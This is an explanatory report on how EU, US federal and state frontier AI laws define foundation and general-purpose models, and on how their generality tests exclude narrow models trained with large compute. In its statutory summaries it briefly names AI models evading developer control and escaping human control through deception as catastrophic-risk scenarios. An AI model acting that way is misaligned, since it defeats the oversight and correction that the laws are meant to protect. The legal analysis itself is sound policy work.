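# How legal definitions of foundation and general-purpose AI models leave out narrow systems trained with large compute

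## How frontier AI laws decide which models they cover

Frontier AI laws place duties, mostly of disclosure, on the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new model by the day of its release, and must notify the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The statute, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime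 without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Most AI models come nowhere near causing harm on that scale, so a law needs a way to identify the few that might. Legislators in several places have settled on two conditions. The model must be general, meaning that it can do many different things, and its developer must have used more than a set amount of computation to train it. The heaviest duties apply only to models that meet both conditions, so a model built for one job, such as forecasting the weather, stays outside these laws however much computation went into it.

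Four legal texts have shaped this approach:

- The EU AI Act has bound the providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to set US federal policy on AI safety, is no longer in force, because President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms.
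- California's SB 53, or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

The two state laws closely resemble each other. New York's legislature first passed its own bill, then amended it in 2026, and most of the amendments brought it into line with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Enforcement is recent. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November. No federal statute overrides the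 state laws so far, but a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

### Training, parameters and compute

The AI models these laws address are very large mathematical functions. A model takes in numbers that represent words, pixels or air pressures, then multiplies and adds to produce other numbers. The result depends on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the function (SB 53 uses the term "model weight"). The number of parameters can range from a few million in a small model to hundreds of billions in a large one.

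Training sets a model's parameters. A model that forecasts temperature, for example, starts with random parameters, so its forecasts are worthless. The training software gives it one day's readings and compares its forecast for the next day, say 19 degrees, with the 12 degrees that thermometers recorded. The software then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, adjusts them all accordingly, and moves on to the next example. After many rounds, the forecasts become good. A chatbot's model is trained the same way, except that it receives a passage of text and predicts the next word. Researchers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answer.

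All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of such operations that went into training it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred trillion trillion. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the figure with a short multiplication:

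training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The threshold in both the Californian and the New York law is 10^26 FLOP. A company would use that much if it ran 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days (10^4 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 10^26).

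Developers usually train a finished model further on a smaller, more specific body of data, such as medical questions with expert answers. This is called fine-tuning, and it slightly changes the model's existing parameters. The laws differ in how they treat it. California and New York count fine-tuning compute toward their thresholds, so if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and other later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. The EU also has a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore use up to 10^24 FLOP without taking on a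 provider's duties.

The Commission also relies on the term "modality", which means a type of input or output that a model handles, such as text, speech, images or robot movements. A text-to-image model takes in one modality and puts out another.

### Narrow and general models

A narrow model can competently do only one task or a small family of related tasks. The model that reads number plates at a car park barrier, for example, is very good at turning a photograph of a plate into text, but it can't produce anything useful from a photograph of a rash or a request to translate a menu. A general model, such as a chatbot, can do many different kinds of tasks. The same chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, check a child's fractions and find the fault in a spreadsheet formula.

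A model that does only one thing is narrow whether it is cheap to train, like car-park software, or very expensive. Generality comes in degrees, and there is no natural point at which a model stops being narrow. A legislature that wants to regulate only general models therefore has to draw the line itself. Each of the laws does so in one part of its definition, the generality test.

### Why legislators count operations

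Legislators would ideally regulate models according to what the models can do. But a developer can find this out only by testing a model after training, when the money has been spent and the model already exists. So the laws use a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for capability.

Proxies are common outside AI. Most countries set a minimum driving age because age is easier to verify than good judgement at the wheel, though it is sometimes a poor proxy for it. A ban on driving at fifteen also covers the occasional fifteen-year-old who would drive safely. This is over-inclusion, which in AI law means covering models that do not pose the risk the law is meant to address. The same ban does not cover reckless forty-year-olds. This is under-inclusion, which in AI law means missing models that do pose the risk.

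Training compute has practical advantages as a proxy. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria. Companies have to plan their chips and schedules months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a training run will use. Outsiders who know the number of chips and the length of the run can also make a decent estimate.

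The other reason is that, at least among language models, those trained with more compute have generally been more capable. On this basis, the EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

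Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, and the link changes as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes it necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

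The Commission has also used compute as evidence that a model is general. Its working paper of early 2025 proposed around 10^22 FLOP as a proxy for both generality and capability, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft with the final text. The final guidelines of July 2025 raised the figure to 10^23, which the Commission equates with a typical model of one billion parameters and a large dataset. They also require that the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission treats these criteria as indicative, so a model that meets them may not be general, and one that falls short may still be.

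Laws need a second condition because the calculation above multiplies only chips, speed and time, so the result doesn't depend on what the data are about. Ten thousand chips running for 116 days use 10^26 FLOP whether they train on books and web pages or on satellite soundings of the atmosphere. A rule based only on compute would treat the resulting models alike, although the first is a chatbot that can discuss chemistry and write computer code and the second is a weather simulator.

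### The two-test design

The laws combine a generality test with a compute threshold. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must meet three criteria, one of which is that it be designed for generality of output. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold, to train a weather model on decades of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure measurements, and the model forecasts those same quantities for the next fifteen days. On any ordinary reading, it fails the generality test because it was designed only to forecast the weather. SB 53 would not require the company to publish a transparency report or give notice of safety incidents for this model, or for a later version trained with a hundred times as much compute.

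The result is the same in New York, since the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's on these points. The EU's thresholds are lower, which makes a difference for chatbots and none for the weather model. Here are four invented models under the three laws now on the books:

| Invented model | Training compute | Passes the generality test? | California and New York | EU rules on general-purpose AI models |
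|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Covered as a frontier model | Covered, with high-impact capabilities presumed |
| Medium chatbot | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Not covered: below the threshold | Covered, with high-impact capabilities presumed |
| Weather model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| Number-plate reader | 10^17 FLOP | No | Not covered | Not covered |

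The two American laws also use a company's revenue to decide how much it must do, but not which models are covered. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

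The drafters of the generality test presumably wanted it to exclude weather models. These models are poorly suited to causing any of the harms on California's list, and requiring their developers to write catastrophic-risk reports would be over-inclusive. But the test depends on how many things a model can do, and a model that can do only one thing might still be dangerous. If a developer trained a model solely to design toxins, the test would exclude it too. Whether such models exist, and whether they could cause harm on the scale these laws address, are empirical questions that the definitions do not settle.

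In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that foundation models from smaller companies, or from developers behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. This finding covers only foundation models, so it leaves out narrow ones. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review covers the 10^26 compute threshold but not the definition of "foundation model", which contains the generality test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that any change to the definitions needs the Legislature's approval.

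## The definitions of the EU, the 2023 executive order and the US states

The hypothetical weather model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds every compute threshold in the laws discussed here, but the laws now in force leave it out. Several American texts, including the reporting rule that operated under Executive Order 14110, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, had no generality test and would probably have covered it.

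### The EU AI Act

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to integrate it into a variety of downstream systems, meaning products built on top of the model. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, whether people download it or use it over the internet. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

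Article 3(63) mentions training only as an example. It covers a model "including where" the developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, so a model trained in some other way can still qualify. The article specifies no minimum size or amount of compute and does not mention danger.

More detail comes from the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. They do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Recital 97 bases the definition on a model's functional characteristics, above all its generality and its competence at many distinct tasks, and lists self-supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning as typical training methods. Recital 98 contains the only figure in the Act that bears on generality. Under this recital, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least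 a billion parameters and its developer used large-scale self-supervision to train it on a lot of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks. (The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the Commission's guidelines and appears nowhere in the Act.)

The compute threshold applies at a later stage, after a model has qualified as general-purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Under Article 51, some of these models are classified as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A general-purpose model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 51(2) presumes when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The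 Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, the modalities and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Both routes apply only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not designate the weather model or any other narrow model, even one that turned out to be dangerous. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would cover the weather model if a research institute had built it purely for science.

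The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, dealt mainly with other matters, and the Commission's original proposal for it did not change Article 3(63).

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation model". In export control, "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Under section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a model had to have all of these features:

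- Its developer trained it on "broad data".
- It "generally uses self-supervision", where "generally" leaves room for exceptions.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, many times the EU's figure of one billion.
- It is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

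The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically for cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards for users. Neither the EU's definition of a general-purpose model nor California's definition of a foundation model requires dangerous capability.

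The weather model would not qualify because it applies to one context and has no obvious use in any of the order's three examples. This is so even though it might have tens of billions of parameters, and predicting tomorrow's readings from today's is a form of self-supervision.

However, the definition did not settle who had to report to the government. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, reports were to be required for "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly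 on biological sequence data.

The more natural reading of this interim rule is that compute alone decided whether a model had to be reported, and that a model above the threshold was "potentially" dual-use until somebody found otherwise. A company with a large weather model could have argued instead that section 4.2(b) only supplied thresholds for section 4.2(a), so that "any model" meant any potential dual-use foundation model and the company had nothing to report. But the rule's biological clause counts against this argument. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences is hard to describe as trained on broad data, so if all the conditions of section 3(k) still applied, the clause would have covered few of the models it names.

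Section 4.2(c) of the order, which dealt with foreign customers who rent American cloud computers, also used compute thresholds that applied regardless of a model's purpose. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a model counted as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that maximum speed, the cluster would finish 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days.

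The Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order. Only the interim rule therefore applied during the order's nearly fifteen months, and on the more natural reading, whether a company had to report never depended on the generality test. The definition in section 3(k) did matter for guidance. For example, the order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write red-teaming guidelines for AI developers, "especially" those of dual-use foundation models.

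### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, also relied on compute. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to "covered models", defined as AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It defined artificial intelligence as, roughly, any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The definition of a covered model did not require broad training data or a wide range of tasks.

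The weather model would have met the bill's compute condition. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second needs about 56 million hours to perform 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model would have met the cost condition if an hour on such a chip cost more than about $1.80. The bill was also broad in placing obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

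Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which does not address that objection. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a generality test, so it covers fewer specialised models than SB 1047.

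The definitions in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces from the state's code, start from an equally wide notion of an AI model. Both the weather model and the number-plate reader are AI models under it. An AI model is a foundation model only if it meets three conditions at once:

- It is "trained on a broad data set". The statute gives no measure of breadth. Decades of readings from every country are broad in one sense, but they contain nothing except weather.
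- It is "designed for generality of output". On its wording, this condition concerns what the developer set out to build.
- It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Here the question is also what other people could make of the model later, for example by fine-tuning it.

None of the important words ("broad", "generality", "distinctive") is defined. California's conditions closely match a definition of "foundation model" that the European Parliament proposed for the EU AI Act in June 2023, which required training on broad data at scale, design for generality of output and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. EU legislators had replaced that definition with the wording of Article 3(63) before California adopted its own.

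A company can become a frontier developer before it finishes a model, because the term includes anyone who has started training one and intends to use enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. The definition can be applied this early to the weather model's developer as well as to a chatbot company, because each knows from the start what it is building and what data it will train on.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also distinguishes foundation models from all others. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, "from a source other than a foundation model". The drafters presumably had textbooks and web pages in mind, but the wording also covers narrow models. If a public model that only designs chemicals had already produced instructions for a nerve agent, the developer of a chatbot that gave out the same instructions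 could argue that this created no catastrophic risk under the statute. New York's amended law and the federal FRONTIER Act bill contain the same exclusion.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act without a generality test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Like SB 1047, this definition would have covered the weather model if compute cost more than $1.80 per chip-hour. The Act's duties would have applied to the model's developer, as a "large developer", if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

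The first version also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a small model with the help of a larger one, usually on the larger model's answers. A distilled model counted if it came from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million in compute. The bill's definition of distillation required the small model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so it would not have covered a narrow classifier trained on a large chatbot's answers.

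Governor Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025 after agreeing revisions with the legislature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The New York State Assembly (2026) received the revisions as bill A9449 on 6 January, and the Senate had a companion bill, S8828, with the same definitions. S8828 became law in March 2026 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

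The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. Cooley describes it as removing the cost condition and the distillation clause from the definition of a frontier model while keeping the compute threshold. But the new text also introduced the term "foundation model", with California's three conditions word for word, and this addition excludes the weather model from the law.

One change widens coverage and the other narrows it. A chatbot trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, on the same chips at $2 an hour, would cost about $61 million in compute. The first version did not cover it, but the amended version does. The first version did cover a weather model that cost $500 million to train, but the amended version does not.

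Law firms' summaries are an unreliable guide to the three conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) usefully notes that companies which only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. But the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the last condition as "adaptable to a range of tasks", while the statute's wording is "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A weather model that people could adapt to predict floods, crop yields and the output of wind farms might meet the paraphrased condition but would be much less likely to meet the statutory one.

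MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says New York added a generality test to match the scope of California's law. The legislature's ten findings at the start of the amendment do not mention narrow models or explain why the law should leave them out. They do list wildfire forecasting and climate modelling among the benefits of AI, which suggests that lawmakers did not see such models as a danger.

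The first version of New York's law was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment postponing it to 1 January 2027 on 27 March, eight days after that date. On a literal reading, New York therefore had a frontier AI law without a generality test for about a week.

The amended Act also has exceptions based on who trains the model. It does not apply to Empire AI, a New York research consortium, or to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university's chatbot could therefore be outside the law even if it meets the generality test and exceeds the compute threshold.

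### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier, engrossed version of the bill, has the same three conditions as California's law. It also encourages developers to voluntarily report critical safety incidents involving "foundation models that are not frontier models", which are general models below the compute threshold. It has no similar provision for narrow models above the threshold.

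A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, with no requirement that it be a foundation model. The version with the generality test became law instead. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature would extend that test to another state, repeating California's three conditions verbatim.

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have proposed both designs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, defines a foundation model by California's three conditions and adds that it must be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce. The threshold is again 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation, and would have to choose the level that best ensures that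 the law covers models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. But the bill provides no power to lower the threshold or change the three conditions. If a narrow model turned out to present a catastrophic risk, the Under Secretary could not use this provision to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the Act.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act largely follows the state laws in defining a frontier model, although it also sets a minimum revenue for frontier developers. A Senate bill, S. 2938, takes the approach of SB 1047 and New York's first text. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would bar anyone from deploying one without complying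 with a Department of Energy testing programme. Under that definition, the developer of the weather model would also have to comply with the programme.

All of these remain proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the FRONTIER Act was being rewritten and its full new text was not yet public. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models, sets no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

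The choice between the two designs has probably made little difference so far, because few models of any kind are above the threshold. Crowell & Moring put the current number at a handful and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As the total grows, it is more likely to include narrow models.

The table below sets out the wording of each text. "None" means that the definition has no condition of that kind.

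| Text | Status | Data | Training method | Size | Tasks | Risk | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | Binding on providers since 2 August 2025 | "Large amount of data", as an example | Self-supervision, as an example | None; one billion parameters in recital 98 | "Wide range of distinct tasks" | None | None for basic duties; above 10^25, high-impact capabilities presumed |
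| Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | Revoked 20 January 2025 | "Broad data" | "Generally uses self-supervision" | At least tens of billions of parameters | "Wide range of contexts" | High performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk | None |
| Executive Order 14110, interim reporting rule | Revoked 20 January 2025 | None, but a lower threshold for biological sequence data | None | None | None | None | 10^26 |
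| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | None | None | None | None | None | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | "Broad data set" | None | None | "Generality of output"; "wide range of distinctive tasks" | None | 10^26 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Signed 19 December 2025; replaced 27 March 2026 | None | None, except for distilled models | None | None | None | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million; $5 million for distilled models |
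| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | As SB 53 | None | None | As SB 53 | None | 10^26 |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | As SB 53 | None | None | As SB 53 | None | 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, not passed | As SB 53 | None | None | As SB 53 | None | 10^26, which the Under Secretary could raise |

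## Tests of purpose, design and capability

Most of these laws require a model to be general, but they define generality differently. A model is general under a purpose test if its provider intends people to use it for many things. It is general under a design test if its developer built it to produce general output, and under a capability test if it can do many tasks, regardless of what anyone intended.

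Tests of purpose, design and capability classify most models the same way. Under all three, a large chatbot is general and a number-plate reader is not. The tests give different results when a model's abilities do not match its developer's plans, or when the developer has a reason to misdescribe those plans.

### How the EU changed its test

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by their "intended purpose". Face-matching software could be high-risk if its provider sold it to the police, but not if it was sold for sorting family photographs. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's popularity in late 2022 left legislators trying to fit models with many shifting purposes into this scheme.

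The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began working on rules for general-purpose AI some months before ChatGPT was released. Its working party discussed a French draft in May 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, the draft covered systems designed for tasks such as image and speech recognition.

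The Council's position of 6 December 2022 used a purpose test. A system was general-purpose if its provider intended it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, translating or answering questions. "General" described how many products a system could go into, so a system that did only one thing could qualify. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) gives speech recognition software as an example, although a model that only transcribes speech is narrow on most definitions.

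The Council would have had a later implementing act adapt the high-risk rules to these systems, rather than applying the rules directly. A provider could have avoided the rules altogether by excluding, in good faith, every high-risk use in its instructions. Even so, BusinessEurope, a federation of national business associations, objected that regulating general-purpose AI broadly went against the Act's risk-based logic. The objection has some force if risk depends on purpose, because a system with no particular purpose then has no particular level of risk.

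Parliament moved the focus from AI systems, the products people use, to the models inside them. Its position of 14 June 2023, published in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), added a design test. A foundation model had to be trained on broad data, be adaptable to many tasks and be "designed for generality of output". The same position defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". This is nearly the opposite of the Council's definition, because it classifies a system as general based on uses its provider did not plan.

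In recital 60g of its text, Parliament explained that pre-trained models with a limited set of applications should not count as foundation models "because of their greater interpretability which makes their behaviour less unpredictable". It is plausible that narrow models are more predictable, since a weather model can only produce forecasts. The claim about interpretability is weaker, because a weather model with billions of parameters may be as hard to understand internally as a chatbot. Predictability also doesn't make a narrow model safe, since the model can be reliably good at a dangerous task.

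The design condition disappeared in the final negotiations. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from December of that year, already contains the capability test of Article 3(63), which requires significant generality and competence at many distinct tasks. The draft's annex on technical documentation requires providers to state the tasks that the model is intended to perform and what it is designed to optimise for, but these statements do not determine whether the model is general-purpose. The final Act kept both documentation requirements.

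### Where California's wording came from

Nearly two years later, California adopted the condition the EU had dropped. SB 53 repeats two of Parliament's phrases word for word, "designed for generality of output" and "wide range of distinctive tasks", and changes "broad data at scale" to "a broad data set".

The other likely source of California's definition is the Stanford research centre that coined the term "foundation model". Stanford's definition, which Miranda Bogen quotes in her entry on SB 53 for Lenhart and colleagues, describes a model that is trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of "downstream" tasks. Neither this definition nor the one in Executive Order 14110, which also drew on the research term, has a condition about design. Bogen concludes that California started from Stanford's definition and that deliberations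 over the EU AI Act probably influenced the design condition.

The wording suggests a closer link than that. California's drafters probably took Parliament's text or something copied from it, since they are unlikely to have arrived independently at both "generality of output" and "distinctive tasks". "Distinctive" is a slightly odd word for tasks that merely differ from one another, and Article 3(63) uses "distinct". This is an inference from the words, and Bogen cites no statement by the drafters.

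The definition mixes different kinds of test. "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" is a capability condition, and a loose one, because it includes what a model could do after fine-tuning. The requirement for a broad data set concerns how the developer trained the model. "Designed for generality of output" can be read as a condition on either design or purpose. A model must meet all of these conditions, so failing any one puts it outside the law.

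### What "designed for" could mean

Suppose a company trains a model on a large share of the public web, solely to translate contracts. If "designed for" refers to the company's aim, the model is narrow. If it refers to how the company built the model, the training data, the training method and the range of outputs that the model's structure allows all suggest that the model is general. Recital 60e of Parliament's text is closer to the second reading, because it describes foundation models as coming from "algorithms designed to optimize for generality and versatility of output".

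In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a local ordinance on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It took "designed" to refer to the manufacturer's design and an object's objective features, and said the intent of the shop or the customer did not matter. The case does not bind a court interpreting SB 53, but a regulator could reasonably cite it to give more weight to how a developer built a model than to what the developer says about it.

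Even on that reading, the result depends on the level of description. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) describes the same difficulty with counting use cases. When a language model translates posts on a social network, its use could be "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", meaning predicting the next word or part of a word. The model seems very general on the first description and extremely narrow on the last. A lawyer could accurately describe any chatbot's design as next-token prediction, which would make nearly every language model narrow.

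The AI Act avoids some of this difficulty for high-risk systems by relying on documents. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises its software for screening job applicants can't easily claim later that it meant the software for something else. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. Lenhart and colleagues, using an example from Boine and Rolnick (2025), say it is unclear whether, under this last rule, a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate pupils or the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

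El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the Act's combination of rules is absurd because it restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare it to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye. The comparison omits that a product built on a general model also becomes high-risk if its purpose is high-risk. Still, the two sets of rules give a company whose specialised product would be high-risk an incentive to present it as a general tool with no particular purpose. California's law creates the opposite incentive, because a developer gains by presenting a general model as a specialised one.

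### Four difficult models

The tests give different results for the four hypothetical models below. Each model's total training compute is above 10^26 FLOP, so only the generality test matters in California.

| Invented model | Stated purpose | Design, judged by how the developer built it | Capability | EU Article 3(63) | SB 53's "foundation model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model that can also write code and answer medical questions | Narrow | General | General | Met | Depends on the meaning of "designed for" |
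| Chatbot that does everything badly | General | General | Not general | Not met | Probably met |
| Chatbot fine-tuned to sort insurance claims | Narrow | General at first, then narrow | Usually still general | Met if it keeps its other abilities | Unclear |
| Chatbot sold only as an airline's booking assistant | Narrow | General | General | Met | Met, unless the owner's description counts |

The translation model's developer trained it on text in a hundred languages and planned for it only to translate. The legal category exists because models can have abilities that nobody planned. Bogen describes SB 53's definition as a response to models that can do many tasks without anyone having designed or trained them specifically for those tasks. A purpose test would miss the clearest example of such a model, and so would a design test that relied on the developer's aims.

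A developer might train a model on broad data to be a general assistant, but the training could go wrong and leave it producing fluent nonsense. Article 3(63) excludes this model because the article requires a model to perform tasks "competently". Stan Adams notes in his entry for Lenhart and colleagues that the Commission's guidelines do not explain that word. He also questions the assumption that only competent models pose risks worth regulating, since incompetence in people is often a reason to regulate. SB 53 has no equivalent word, so the failed model counts as adaptable to many tasks if "adaptable" requires only that someone can train it to attempt them. The same question arises early in every training run, when the model does everything badly. California needs a definition that applies at that point, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training.

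Fine-tuning a model for one job usually changes its behaviour much more than it reduces its abilities, though heavy fine-tuning can erase more of them. A chatbot fine-tuned to sort claims may therefore still write a decent essay if asked. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts the compute of later modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but it does not say whether the modified model must meet the design condition again. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a general model, then 2 × 10^25 to turn it into a claims sorter. The general model is below the threshold for a frontier model. The claims sorter's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it, but the developer can argue that it designed this version for a single output. If that argument succeeds, neither version is a frontier model.

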